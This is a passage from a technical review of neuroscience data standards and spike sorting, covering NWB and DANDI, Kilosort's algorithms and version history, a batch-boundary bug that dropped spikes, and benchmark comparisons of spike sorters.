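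The required format makes the archive easier to search. DANDI can extract the species and recording method from many of the files instead of relying on the depositor's summary. One of its tools scans mouse recordings every night for brain regions and electrode coordinates and displays them on a three-dimensional atlas. The tool covers 353 brain structures but only 48 datasets, far fewer than the archive holds. A dataset appears only if the tool can match its region names to the atlas, which it can't do with entries such as "unknown".

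A common format can also keep old recordings usable. DANDI's *Place Cells in Space* describes data from three rats that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1998 with electrodes in the hippocampus. DANDI published the data as eight NWB files more than 25 years later. Its staff used current software to map where the rats were when each neuron fired, and the maps closely matched those from the original analysis. The work also depended on NASA's curators, who had preserved the original files and knew what they contained.

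DANDI encourages depositors to compress their files. In its tests on a 384-channel Neuropixels recording, one common method reduced a million samples from 768 megabytes to 355 without changing any values. At that rate, the hour-long example would shrink from 83 gigabytes to about 38.

An archive has to pay for storage and for staff to check data, answer questions and repair software as the systems around it change. One data steward described this work to Iyer and colleagues as "like rebuilding a raft as you're floating on it". DANDI had received about $8.3 million from the NIH by June 2024, but the BRAIN Initiative's budget fell significantly that year. Laboratories that convert their data for DANDI are relying on its funding to continue.

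Brain imaging had a widely used standard earlier. The Brain Imaging Data Structure, or BIDS, began with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans and specifies how researchers should name, arrange and describe their files. It leaves the measurements in formats that each field already uses, whereas NWB puts them inside its own file. *A comparison of neuroelectrophysiology databases* concludes that NWB's approach makes data harder to convert but more standardised. Like NWB, BIDS separates raw from processed data and allows extensions. De Vries and colleagues report that OpenNeuro, an archive that requires BIDS, already had data from more than 20,000 people in 2021. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS)* (2023), its developers write that few of them had expected in 2015 that the project would be so successful or cope so well with its founder's departure, and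 they credit its many contributors. DANDI borrows from BIDS for naming and grouping files, and accepts brain images in that format.

### Too restrictive and not restrictive enough

De Vries and colleagues report that some people find NWB too restrictive, because a laboratory often needs a dedicated programmer to convert its files. Others think it should be stricter, because it doesn't require enough metadata, especially about behavioural tasks. Both criticisms can be right, since each required field makes more work for depositors, but later users have to manage without any information the depositors leave out.

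Conversion has become easier. *NeuroConv* (Mayorquin, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library, developed with more than 50 laboratories, that converts 47 formats to NWB. The library has a component for each format that reads the data and any metadata in the original files. The user corrects or adds details and then writes the NWB file. A simple conversion takes about five lines of code. The library can also combine voltages, sorted spikes and tracked movements from separate files and align them using shared timing pulses. It reads many of the formats through existing tools, including SpikeInterface.

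But five lines are enough only if the original files are in a supported format and contain the necessary information. Many laboratories use their own MATLAB files or spreadsheets, sometimes with a layout that changes from year to year, and somebody has to write code to convert them. A converter also can't supply information that nobody recorded, such as an animal's age. NeuroConv users need to know some Python, although a companion program, NWB GUIDE, offers a graphical interface for people who don't. In 2025, Mayorquin and colleagues were developing an assistant based on a language model to write conversion code and check the resulting files.

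García Murillo and colleagues propose avoiding conversion. With their software, NDI, a laboratory describes how it organises its files, and analysis programs use that description to read them through a common interface. The laboratory therefore does not need to make a second copy of its data. However, anyone who opens the files later needs both a correct description and working NDI software, while an NWB file contains its own description.

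Another way to avoid conversion is to record directly in NWB, which Open Ephys, a widely used open-source recording system, can already do. Gillon and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't solve the whole problem. The first is that experimenters often gather metadata from notebooks after the recording has begun, so the file may be incomplete when the equipment creates it. In an early version of direct recording, for example, the software left the session description and comments blank, according to Open Ephys' *NWB Format*. The second is that NWB requires all the data in a file to share one clock, but a probe and a camera usually have separate ones. Laboratories tend to align the data afterwards with their own scripts, and sometimes by hand when a device has failed.

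Data from behavioural tasks are harder to standardise than voltage recordings. NeuroConv supports 19 formats for recordings made outside cells but only one for the equipment that controls reward-based tasks. The events in a task also mean different things in different laboratories. If a file lists the code "3" at 12.4 seconds, someone from another laboratory can't tell whether the mouse licked a spout, received water or made a mistake.

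The June 2026 version of NWB improves on this by adding an EventsTable for things that happen at particular moments, with optional durations, and by giving all such tables a fixed place in the file. A related MeaningsTable can explain each code in a column. The EventsTable replaces two older types, which the developers now discourage. It should make events much easier to find and read, but a laboratory can still explain its task badly. Gillon and colleagues found that opinion in the field generally favours recommended practices and sensible defaults over strict rules. That is understandable for a standard that needs volunteers, but it means later users depend on how conscientious those volunteers were.

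Funders' requirements may persuade more laboratories to convert their data. BRAIN Initiative grant holders have to submit data to an approved archive every six months, but the initiative's policy does not set out penalties for failing to do so. Iyer and colleagues, who interviewed 34 scientists, archive staff and others, found that most laboratories had not made training in data standards part of their normal work. One interviewee suggested that each laboratory should have a person who helps the rest share data, so that not everyone has to learn every archive's rules.

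It is hard to say how many laboratories use NWB for their own work. *eLife* initially rejected Rübel and colleagues' paper, and its reviewers thought the paper read like an advertisement. One reviewer thought it overstated adoption, because many of the listed laboratories may have contributed test data without using NWB internally. In their published response, Rübel and colleagues pointed to more than 50 laboratories that had either submitted data to DANDI or worked with the team on converting data. This shows wide interest but does not establish routine use, since a laboratory can convert its files once for publication and keep using its old format day to day.

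The same reviewer suggested that analysis programs would be a better incentive. Scientists have often adopted a format because a program they wanted to use required it, so the reviewer thought the NWB team should put more effort into such programs. *Spyglass is a framework for reproducible and shareable neuroscience research* describes one from the laboratory of Loren Frank, one of NWB's developers. Spyglass manages analyses from raw recordings to final results, and users must convert all their raw data to NWB before they start. The conversion therefore happens at the beginning of a project, when the people who made the recordings are still there to explain them.

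## Extracting spikes with shared software: Kilosort

The Allen Institute obtained the spike times in its probe survey with Kilosort, a free program. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* describes it as the most widely used spike sorter for Neuropixels probes. Kilosort takes the raw voltages and the positions of the recording sites and returns a list of spike times, each with a unit number. Marius Pachitariu wrote the first version as a postdoc at University College London, in a laboratory that was helping to test Neuropixels probes, according to Janelia (2024). He now leads a group at Janelia and has released four more versions.

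### A recording as a sum of templates

The classic method of cutting out a snippet at each threshold crossing works badly when two neighbouring neurons fire within a millisecond of each other, because their spikes overlap in the snippet and its shape doesn't match either one.

Pachitariu, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Fast and accurate spike sorting of high-channel count probes with KiloSort* (2016), started instead from a model of the whole recording. Voltages from different cells roughly add up, so they wrote the recording as

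V(i, t) = Σₖ xₖ · Tₙ₍ₖ₎(i, t − sₖ) + noise

V(i, t) is the voltage on channel i at time t. Spike k comes from neuron n(k), begins at time sₖ and has size xₖ. Tₙ is the template of neuron n, its average voltage pattern across the channels, which typically lasts 61 samples, or about two milliseconds. Given only V, the program has to find templates, times and sizes that leave as little of the recording as possible unexplained.

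### Filtering, whitening and drift correction

*Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version. Kilosort4 first subtracts the median across all channels at each moment, which removes interference that reaches the whole probe, such as electrical noise in the room. It then filters out frequencies below 300 Hz. The 2016 paper recommended the opposite order, but the developers now subtract first so that the filter can't spread a large artefact into neighbouring samples.

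Distant neurons produce spikes that are too faint to sort but reach many channels at once, so the background noise on those channels is correlated. The next step, whitening, removes this correlation by replacing each channel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. Suppose two channels have equally strong noise with a correlation of 0.8. The whitened first channel is then about 1.49 times the first channel minus 0.75 times the second. A deflection of 10 on both channels shrinks to about 7.5, while a deflection of 10 on the first channel alone grows to about 15. Kilosort calculates the weights for each channel from its 32 nearest channels.

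Drift correction comes last. When the brain moves relative to the probe, a neuron's spikes shift to different recording sites. Kilosort's *Drift correction* explains that if a neuron slips out of range whenever the animal moves, movement seems to inhibit the neuron. Kilosort estimates the drift from the spikes, in steps of about two seconds. If spikes all along the probe appear 10 microns higher than before, the probe has probably sunk by 10 microns. The program then estimates what each site would have recorded had the probe stayed still. It can't follow movements much faster than the two-second steps, because shorter steps contain too few spikes.

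### Learning the templates

For a first-generation Neuropixels probe, Kilosort4 begins with 46,080 generic templates, one for each combination of six typical spike shapes, five widths and 1,536 positions. It compares them with the recording and marks a spike wherever a template fits better than the alternatives nearby in space and time.

This pass misses about half the spikes, mostly because they overlap with others. That does little harm, since the program is unlikely to miss every spike from the same neuron. It groups the detected spikes by shape within each 40-micron stretch of the probe, then averages each group to get the learned templates. Two similar neurons can share a template at this stage, which is acceptable because Kilosort4 separates neurons later.

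### Subtracting one spike to find another

The program now searches the recording again with the learned templates, using a procedure called matching pursuit. It finds the template and time that account for the most signal, subtracts that spike, and repeats the search on what remains.

An example shows why the subtraction matters. Neuron A has the template (−2, −10, −4, 2) and neuron B has (−1, −5, −3, 1). B fires one sample after A on the same channel, with a little noise. For simplicity, every spike is exactly the size of its template.

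| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's spike | −2 | −10 | −4 | 2 | 0 | |
| B's spike | 0 | −1 | −5 | −3 | 1 | |
| Noise | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| Recording | −2 | −10 | −9 | −2 | 1 | 190 |
| After subtracting A | 0 | 0 | −5 | −4 | 1 | 42 |
| After subtracting B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The recording has only one trough, so a program that looks for troughs would report one spike. Matching pursuit compares each template with the data at each starting point. Subtracting a template T from data D reduces the sum of squares by 2(T·D) − T·T, where the dot means multiplying the two sample by sample and adding the results. For A at sample 1, T·D is 4 + 100 + 36 − 4 = 136 and T·T is 124, so the reduction is 272 − 124 = 148. The largest reduction for B at this stage is 118, also at sample 1, where B did not fire.

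The program therefore subtracts A, which reveals a second trough at sample 3. B now fits best at sample 2, its true starting point, with a reduction of 40. Subtracting B leaves only the noise.

On a real probe, Kilosort does this for hundreds of templates on hundreds of channels. Subtracting a spike changes the data only near that spike, so a graphics processor can subtract many spikes at once if they are far apart. Kilosort4 repeats the cycle 50 times. Pachitariu and colleagues call Kilosort the only major spike sorter that performs this subtraction. That seems too strong, since *Opening the black box* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026) describes related procedures from three other sorters.

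### Grouping spikes with a graph

Earlier versions treated each template as a likely neuron. Kilosort4 discards the templates after matching pursuit and groups the spikes again. For each spike, it uses the data left after subtracting all the other spikes. For B in the example, this is the row (0, 0, −5, −4, 1), which still contains the noise but not A.

It then builds a graph, a network in which each spike has links to the spikes most similar to it. To save time, it looks for these neighbours only within a sample of the spikes. A good grouping has many links inside each group and few between groups. Network researchers measure this with a quantity called modularity:

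H = (1/2m) Σ_c (e_c − γK_c²/2m)

Here m is the number of links in the graph, e_c is the number inside cluster c, and K_c is the sum of the link counts of all spikes in c. The term K_c²/2m is the number of links expected inside the cluster if each spike kept its number of links but had random partners. A higher γ favours smaller clusters.

Kilosort4 starts with 200 rough clusters and repeatedly moves each spike to the cluster where it has the most neighbours, with a penalty for large clusters, which would otherwise absorb the spikes of neurons that fire rarely. For a spike with k links to neighbours, of which n lead into cluster c, the score is n − γk(K_c/2m), where K_c/2m is the cluster's share of all links and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a spike has ten links. Six lead into a big cluster that accounts for 60% of all links, and four into a small one that accounts for 10%.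 With γ at 1, the big cluster scores 6 − 6 = 0 and the small one 4 − 1 = 3, so the spike joins the small cluster.

Standard programs for maximising modularity, such as Louvain and Leiden, go on to merge whole clusters when that raises the total. Pachitariu and colleagues found that these programs work poorly on neural recordings, where one cluster may have 100,000 spikes and another fewer than 1,000. With a low γ they merge neurons that have few spikes, and with a high γ they can break a neuron that has many into hundreds of pieces. Kilosort4 stops after moving individual spikes. This usually produces too many clusters but rarely puts two neurons in one, and joining two pieces is much easier than splitting a mixture correctly.

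### The merging tree and its two tests

To decide which pieces belong together, Kilosort4 calculates for each pair of clusters

2mK_ij / (k_i k_j)

where K_ij is the number of links between clusters i and j, and k_i and k_j are their total numbers of links. This is the actual number of links between the two clusters divided by the number expected by chance. The program joins the pair with the highest ratio, recalculates, and continues until it has a complete tree. It then works down from the top of the tree and decides at each fork whether the two branches are different neurons.

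One test compares the shapes of the spikes. The program finds the direction along which the two groups differ most and plots how the spikes are distributed along it. Two neurons should produce two peaks with a dip between them. The score is 1 minus the height of the dip divided by the height of the lower peak. With peaks of 100 and 40 and a dip of 10, the score is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. If the dip were 36, the score would be 0.1, which is weak evidence for separating the groups.

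But one neuron can also produce two peaks, for example when drift changes the shape of its spikes. The other test therefore uses the refractory period, the one to five milliseconds after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. Two independent neurons will sometimes fire within a millisecond of each other, so if the spikes in one group almost never fall that close to the spikes in the other, both groups probably come from the same neuron. Kilosort4 keeps the groups together, even if their spike shapes differ, when there are fewer than a quarter of the near-coincidences expected from independent neurons and the shortage has less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. One sentence in the paper's methods gives the reverse rule, but the accompanying figure and the later merging step both match the rule described here.

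The refractory test works only if the two groups are active during the same part of the recording, because otherwise their spikes would not coincide even if they came from different neurons. After finishing each stretch of the probe, Kilosort4 applies the test again to similar-looking units along the whole probe. People who sort spikes by hand rely mostly on the same two kinds of evidence, but Wood and colleagues found that they can disagree widely about the result.

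### What each version kept and replaced

All five versions filter and whiten the data and use matching pursuit. Most of the other parts have changed.

| Version | Drift | Learning templates | Assigning spikes to units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilosort1 (2016) | No correction | Scaled k-means, which groups spikes by shape but lets their size vary | By matching template, with a final merging step |
| Kilosort2 (2018) | Templates follow the neurons as they move | Scaled k-means, plus new templates from what matching leaves unexplained | By matching template, with automatic splits and merges |
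| Kilosort2.5 (2020) | Shifts the data to undo the movement | As in Kilosort2 | As in Kilosort2 |
| Kilosort3 (2021) | As in Kilosort2.5 | Recursive pursuit, which keeps dividing groups of spikes | Recursive pursuit on the extracted spikes |
| Kilosort4 (2023) | As in Kilosort2.5, with small changes | Graph clustering | Graph clustering and a merging tree |

Before the first version of Kilosort, another group had modelled recordings with templates, but its method was too slow for large probes. In 2016, Pachitariu and colleagues treated spikes as separate events and moved the work to a graphics processor, which let them sort a 128-channel recording in 29 minutes on average. KlustaKwik, an established program, needed one to two weeks (10,000 to 20,000 minutes) on a computing cluster.

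Kilosort2 automated decisions that people had made by hand, but it did not remove the need for human judgment. *Arousal Modulates Retinal Output* sorted recordings from one brain structure with the original Kilosort and from another with Kilosort2, and still checked all the results manually.

The change in version 2.5 was less gradual. *Neuropixels 2.0* (Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the new drift correction together with a new probe, whose recording sites are aligned and closer together than before, partly to make the correction work better. The new method was incompatible with Kilosort2's way of following drift, and the developers dropped the older one. Pachitariu, Rossant and colleagues advised in *MouseLand/Kilosort2* that version 2.0 might still suit some equipment better, including single electrodes and probes with sites more than 30 microns apart vertically.

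Kilosort4 still depends heavily on some of the parts it inherited. Pachitariu and colleagues switched off one step at a time and sorted simulated recordings. Performance fell sharply without drift correction, which dates from version 2.5, without matching pursuit, which dates from version 1, and without the refractory test between clusters. Removing other steps made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because the later clustering repaired the errors. The new methods clearly built on earlier ones, but mostly within one project, where the people who wrote the new parts already understood the old ones.

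### What version 4 took from outside

Kilosort4 also depended on other people's software. Its developers moved from MATLAB to Python and replaced their own graphics-processor code with PyTorch, a library made for training neural networks. They used faiss, a search library, to find neighbouring spikes because it was faster than the alternatives they tried. The modularity formula came from network science. Users check the output in Phy, a separate program. They can convert NWB and several other formats with SpikeInterface, a Python library that also runs many other spike sorters.

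To test drift correction, Kilosort's developers needed to know how the same neuron's spikes look from many positions, which requires recordings with a lot of drift. They examined 512 Neuropixels recordings from the International Brain Laboratory and found 11 in which the probe had drifted smoothly over at least 40 microns. From these they built a collection of 597 units with spike shapes at different depths. Such recordings would have been hard to get any other way, because at that rate a group with 50 recordings of its own could expect about one.

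They chose the amounts of drift in their simulations from the same 512 recordings and used three very stable ones for other tests. Kilosort4 can also take its typical spike shapes from the laboratory's data instead of estimating them from the user's recording. This meets the strict definition of building on a resource, because the shared recordings were an input to the work and, through the spike shapes, to the program itself.

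The International Brain Laboratory had in turn rewritten Kilosort 2.5 in Python because the original was not scalable, reproducible or stable enough for the laboratory's purposes, according to *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. It used this version, pyKilosort, to sort the recordings that Kilosort4's developers later used.

### A gap every 2.1866 seconds

A full recording is too large to process at once, so Kilosort divides it into batches. In versions 2, 2.5 and 3, a batch was 65,600 samples long, which is 2.1866 seconds at 30,000 samples a second. Kilosort's documentation now warns that two bugs caused these versions to detect fewer spikes for about seven milliseconds at each boundary between batches. The affected share of the recording is

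0.007 ÷ 2.1866 = 0.0032, or about 0.3%.

An hour contains about 1,646 boundaries, so the gaps add up to some 11.5 seconds.

The International Brain Laboratory described the problem in Kilosort's GitHub issue 594, *Spike holes*. Its staff had looked for moments when a whole probe appeared silent for more than seven milliseconds and measured the intervals between them. In more than 600 recordings, these intervals clustered at multiples of the batch length. The staff found the same pattern in published recordings by Nicholas Steinmetz, one of Kilosort's original developers, and in the Allen Institute's Visual Coding survey.

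The gaps are hard to see in one stretch of data because neurons often go seven milliseconds without spiking. To test for them, Pachitariu divided each spike's time by the batch length and counted how many spikes had each remainder. This overlays the batches, so the more than 1,600 gaps in an hour of data line up and produce an obvious dip in the counts.

The Steinmetz recordings had gaps at half the usual interval, probably because they were sorted with the first version of Kilosort, whose default batch was 32,768 samples. Pachitariu confirmed that one of the two bugs also affected version 1, although the documentation's warning does not mention that version.

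Fixing the problem took several attempts. The first patch removed the gaps but shifted the spike times, and users noticed that their units' average shapes had turned into noise. After Pachitariu corrected this, one user still found gaps because he had kept the old batch size, which the patched program could no longer use. Another found that the corrected version 2 still came with the old setting. Because the code and the discussion were public, users could test the program on their own recordings, and they caught mistakes that the developer had missed.

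### Which results a periodic gap can change

Losing 0.3% of the spikes hardly affects an average firing rate, since a neuron that fires ten times a second would appear to fire 9.97 times. Comparisons between stimuli are also fairly safe if the stimuli aren't synchronised with the batches. The Allen Institute's drifting gratings began every three seconds, so the gaps fell at different points in different presentations. Fritsche and colleagues divided one firing rate by another to measure adaptation, and a loss that affects both rates equally cancels out.

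The gaps matter more when an analysis depends on precise timing across many neurons, because every unit on the probe loses spikes at the same moment. Suppose a probe records 400 units that fire independently, each averaging five spikes a second. Together they produce 2,000 spikes a second, and by chance all 400 would be silent for seven milliseconds only about six times an hour. If every gap were complete, the bug would add more than 1,600 such silences an hour, so most of the brief pauses a researcher found across the whole population would be errors.

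Gaps every 2.1866 seconds also create a false rhythm at about 0.46 cycles per second and at multiples of that rate. It could be mistaken for one of the brain's own slow rhythms, and it would stand out more in a longer recording because its timing is so regular. If two probes started recording together and shared a clock, their gaps would coincide, which could make separate brain regions seem coordinated.

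In *Kilosort2 Bug Fix*, a discussion on the Allen Institute's user forum, someone asked whether the institute had corrected the Visual Coding survey. The reply was that the survey had not changed since 2019 and that the institute was unlikely to re-sort it, because the bug removed at most 0.3% of the spikes. The loss was probably much smaller, since Pachitariu estimated that Kilosort2 missed about 30% of the spikes in a window of roughly four milliseconds, or about 0.05% of all spikes.

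That decision seems sensible for most uses of the survey, because sorting again would change the list of units and make new results harder to compare with papers based on the old list. Anyone studying shared pauses or slow rhythms can leave out the few milliseconds around each boundary, or re-sort the raw voltages.

The episode shows a risk of shared software. When each laboratory wrote its own sorter, a mistake affected only that laboratory's results, and another group's results could expose it. With Kilosort, the same mistake affected data from several large projects, so a false rhythm could have been replicated across datasets. But the mistake was also easy to recognise because hundreds of recordings had been sorted in the same way.

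### A small team and several versions in use

Many laboratories depend on Kilosort, but a few people bear most of the responsibility for it. The paper on version 4 has four authors. *MouseLand/Kilosort* (Pennington, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 contributors to a recent release, but many of them work elsewhere and on other things. Pachitariu, the program's main author, told Janelia that he spends most of his time on experiments and data analysis, and "every now and then" can put a few months into a new version. He added that this is easier at Janelia than at institutions where he would have to teach and write grant applications.

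The developers have reduced the work by ending in-depth support for versions 1 to 3 and recommending version 4 to people who have trouble with the older ones. They also don't help with problems running Kilosort through SpikeInterface, which a different team maintains. That is understandable for a small group, but users who combine the two may have to work out for themselves which one is causing a problem.

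Old versions can also stop working without any change to their code. Garcia and colleagues point out that each MATLAB release supports only certain graphics hardware, so versions 1 to 3 are difficult to run on modern machines. They also list six other spike-sorting programs or families of programs that nobody maintains any more, including Klusta and SpyKING-CIRCUS. They blame the lack of maintenance on academic careers, which reward researchers for moving on to new projects.

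They propose breaking sorters into parts that a community can maintain. Within SpikeInterface, they rewrote Kilosort's matching procedure and Kilosort4's graph clustering as separate components, alongside methods from other programs. A researcher can now combine Kilosort's clustering with someone else's matching, or replace one step without writing a whole sorter. Previously, building on Kilosort in this way was practical mainly for its own developers. The drawback is that there are now two versions of the same method, which may diverge over time.

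Even a maintained program's results can change. In *MouseLand/Kilosort*, Pennington, Pachitariu and colleagues released version 4.1.0, which changed the default set of spikes that the clustering step searches for neighbours. Instead of every 20th spike, the program used all of them, up to 25,000 in each section of the probe, which was closer to the published method. This reduced sorting time by 65% for two 13-hour recordings. But some users ran out of memory or found single neurons split into several units, and version 4.1.3 restored the old default in December 2025. With another release, in August 2025, Pennington and colleagues warned that different versions of PyTorch or NumPy, a library for numerical work, can change the output. Citing only "Kilosort4" therefore doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce the sorting exactly.

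The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics began sorting recordings with Kilosort2.5 on a shared computing system in February 2024, and made Kilosort4 the default that November because it was more accurate. But *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* reports that several projects stayed with version 2.5 for consistency. If a project changed sorters halfway through, a difference between its earlier and later animals might come from the software. By August 2025, the system had processed 789 sessions with version 2.5 and 468 with version 4. Those totals include the months before the switch, so they do not show which version people preferred.

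The institute's engineers regard versions 2.5 and 4 as two different spike sorters, which is reasonable given how much the developers replaced. They have continued to update version 4, and the July 2026 release of aind-ephys-pipeline (2026), the institute's sorting software, uses Kilosort 4.1.7. A project that stays with version 2.5 has comparable results throughout, but it has to keep an unsupported program running. If it installs the patch for the missing spikes, its new results will differ slightly from its old ones unless it sorts the old recordings again.

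## Testing spike sorters against one another and against known spikes

A laboratory choosing between Kilosort2.5 and Kilosort4 needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. The sorted output can't show this, because a unit may look clean and still be missing a third of its neuron's spikes. Developers therefore test sorters on recordings where they already know when at least some of the neurons fired.

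### Scoring a unit

Suppose a neuron fired 1,000 times and a sorter reports a unit with 950 spikes. A scoring program pairs each reported spike with a true one if the two are close enough in time, typically within 0.2 or 0.4 milliseconds. If it finds 900 pairs, the sorter missed 100 real spikes and reported 50 false ones. Three measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of reported spikes that are real: 900 ÷ 950 = 0.947.
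- Recall is the share of real spikes that the sorter found: 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9.
- Accuracy counts both kinds of error: 900 ÷ (900 + 100 + 50) = 0.857.

The most important measure depends on the research question. In *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) warn that low precision can make two neurons appear to interact when they don't, while low recall makes neurons seem less active than they are.

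The program also has to match units to neurons. It scores every possible pair, then either takes the best unit for each neuron or finds the best one-to-one assignment. If a sorter has split one neuron into two units, a one-to-one assignment treats one as the match and the other as redundant.

The accuracy formula can also compare two sorters when nobody knows the true spikes, and researchers call the result an agreement score. If each sorter reports a unit with 1,000 spikes, the two units must have 667 spikes in common to reach a score of 0.5.

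A spike sorter can have high average accuracy and still make systematic errors. Garcia, Buccino and Yger (2022), in *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?*, simulated 20 neurons near a 32-channel probe and found that most sorters had an accuracy of about 0.95. But when two neurons with similar templates fired almost simultaneously, every sorter missed some of the spikes. The first two versions of Kilosort handled these collisions best. These errors could mislead someone studying whether neighbouring neurons fire together.

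### Paired, simulated and hybrid recordings

In a paired recording, an experimenter records one neuron from inside, or with an electrode right beside it, while a probe records the same neuron from further away. This provides real spikes from a real brain, but the experiment is difficult and usually yields only one known neuron per recording, so it can't show whether the sorter's other units are real. Pachitariu and colleagues also object that the existing paired recordings are short and come from anaesthetised animals, which makes them easier to sort. The point about anaesthesia is too sweeping, since SpikeForest included 29 paired recordings from awake, behaving mice, but none of its paired recordings lasted longer than 36 minutes.

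In a simulation, a program places model neurons around a virtual probe, calculates the voltages and adds noise. The tester knows every spike and can count units that match no neuron, but it is hard to make the recording realistic. In SpikeForest, most sorters had lower precision than recall on paired recordings, but the reverse was often true on simulated ones. Magland and colleagues took this as a sign that the simulations did not fully reproduce the firing and noise of real recordings.

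A hybrid recording is a real recording into which the tester has inserted spikes with known times. The background noise and drift are real, but the tester doesn't know what the neurons already in the recording were doing, so can't count the false units a sorter reports. The inserted spikes need a template, usually from a neuron that some sorter has already found. If the probe drifted, the tester has to move the template to match. *Opening the black box* (Garcia et al., 2026) points out that this favours any sorter that corrects drift with the same method the tester used to insert the spikes.

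### SpikeForest

Before SpikeForest, most comparisons appeared in papers that introduced a new sorter, whose developers chose the recordings, the competing sorters and the settings. Magland and colleagues built SpikeForest as a common test, using 650 recordings from eleven laboratories with about 35,000 neurons whose spikes were known. Fewer than 300 of these neurons came from paired recordings, and almost all the others were simulated. Running ten sorters on the recordings took 380 hours of processor time, or three to four hours on a computing cluster. A public website showed the results, from each sorter's average down to its errors on a single neuron.

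No sorter was best for every group of recordings, but IronClust, Kilosort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS were each among the most accurate for at least six groups. MountainSort4 did especially well with few channels, and IronClust with simulated data and drift. Kilosort2 remained accurate for some very faint neurons, but it and the original Kilosort crashed more often than the other sorters. Some rankings were fragile. Only 11 of the 15 paired neurons in one group had spikes large enough for any sorter to find, so a single wrong split or merge could change a sorter's average accuracy by 0.05.

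The developers of at least four sorters used SpikeForest to improve their programs. This risks overfitting, in which a program gets better at the test but not at sorting new recordings. Magland and colleagues thought the risk was small because it would be hard to tune a few dozen settings to 650 varied recordings. But they noted that MountainSort4 ranked first on a set of hand-sorted recordings that its developers had used while designing it.

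A more serious problem was that SpikeForest scored only the unit that best matched each known neuron, so a sorter could output hundreds of false units without affecting its score. Magland and colleagues planned to add a measure of false units for simulated recordings.

They also tested the quality measures that laboratories rely on when they have no ground truth. In one set of simulated recordings, the number of spikes impossibly close together in time helped predict the accuracy of IronClust's units but not of Kilosort2's. A cut-off that works well for one sorter may therefore work poorly for another.

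By 2026, according to *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, SpikeForest had not added the more recent sorters and gave an outdated picture of the field. SpikeForest's founders had described earlier comparison websites as unmaintained. Rerunning the test took little effort, but somebody had to install each new sorter, find out why it crashed and choose sensible settings.

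### One interface for many sorters

SpikeInterface, the Python library that SpikeForest used to run the sorters, has lasted better. Trying a second sorter used to take a lot of work, because the programs are written in different languages and expect different file layouts. *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* (Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2020) describes how the library handles these differences with two standard objects. A recording object supplies the voltages, sampling rate, length and channel list in the same way for every file format. A sorting object supplies the units and their spike times.

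Each sorter has a wrapper, code that connects it to these objects. The wrapper puts the recording into the form the sorter needs, writes the sorter's configuration file or MATLAB script, runs the sorter, and turns the output into a sorting object. It also saves the settings and any error messages. A user can switch from Kilosort2 to MountainSort4 by changing one line of code. The 2020 version supported ten sorters and 19 recording formats, and the number of formats has since passed 30.

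Most of the later tests depend on this library. Kilosort's developers used it to run six other sorters and four earlier versions of their own, and the Allen Institute built its 2026 test on it. Without it, each group would have had to write its own code to run each sorter. But an error in the library's code for one sorter could make that sorter look bad in several studies.

### Six sorters on one Allen recording

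Buccino and colleagues used SpikeInterface to run six sorters on 15 minutes of a Neuropixels recording from the Allen Institute. The probe passed through the visual cortex, hippocampus and thalamus. They repeated the comparison on a simulated ten-minute recording of 250 neurons. All the sorters ran with default settings. They counted two units as the same if their agreement score was at least 0.5.

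| | Allen recording | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tridesclous | 187 | 189 |
| HerdingSpikes2 | 210 | 233 |
| IronClust | 233 | 283 |
| HDSort | 317 | 458 |
| Kilosort2 | 446 | 415 |
| SpyKING CIRCUS | 628 | 343 |
| All outputs pooled | 2,031 | 1,921 |
| Units found by two or more sorters | 263 | – |
| Units found by all six | 33 | 139 |

(The six counts for the Allen recording add up to 2,021, ten fewer than the total in the paper.)

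The total of 2,031 units pools the six sorters' outputs, so a neuron that every sorter found appears in it six times. The 33 shared units therefore account for about 198 of the 2,031 entries, or 10%, rather than the 1.6% obtained by dividing 33 by 2,031. The sorters also could not have agreed on more than 187 units, because Tridesclous reported only that many, so they reached 18% of the maximum. This is still low, particularly with such a lenient definition of a match, and Buccino and colleagues found similar disagreement in a Neuropixels recording from another laboratory and in a recording from a retina.

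The same correction changes the simulated result more. The paper reports that all six sorters agreed on 7% of the units, but those 139 shared units make up 834 of the 1,921 pooled entries, or 43%, because each appears once per sorter. They also represent 56% of the 250 true neurons.

Because the true spikes in the simulation were known, Buccino and colleagues could check which of the disputed units were real. Almost every false unit appeared in only one sorter's output, and no sorter had more than four false units that also appeared in another's. Kilosort2 scored above 0.8 on 245 of the 250 neurons, more than any other sorter, but it also reported 147 false units and 21 redundant ones. After Kilosort2's automatic clean-up removed units with too many impossibly close spikes, 93 false units remained.

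This suggests running two sorters and distrusting any unit that only one of them finds. For the simulation, the best pair was Kilosort2 and IronClust, which together identified 96% of the false units and 95% of the real ones. To test this on real data, two experts manually reviewed Kilosort2's output for the Allen recording. Of the Kilosort2 units that another sorter had also found, 85% matched a unit in one expert's final list and 90% matched one in the other's. For units that only Kilosort2 had found, the figures were 19% and 24%.

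The experts' judgments are not ground truth either, since they agreed on only 226 of the 351 units that at least one of them kept. A check based on agreement also penalizes a sorter that is much better than the others, because the neurons that only it can find look like mistakes.

### False units or unrealistic neurons

Kilosort's developers, Pachitariu and colleagues, questioned the simulation, which they could examine because it was public on the DANDI archive. They compared the duration and spatial spread of its spikes with those in a real recording and found that many of the simulated shapes fell outside the normal range. They also ran Kilosort2 on a version with every second sample removed, which halved the number of samples in each spike. They concluded that the unrealistic shapes explained the large number of false units.

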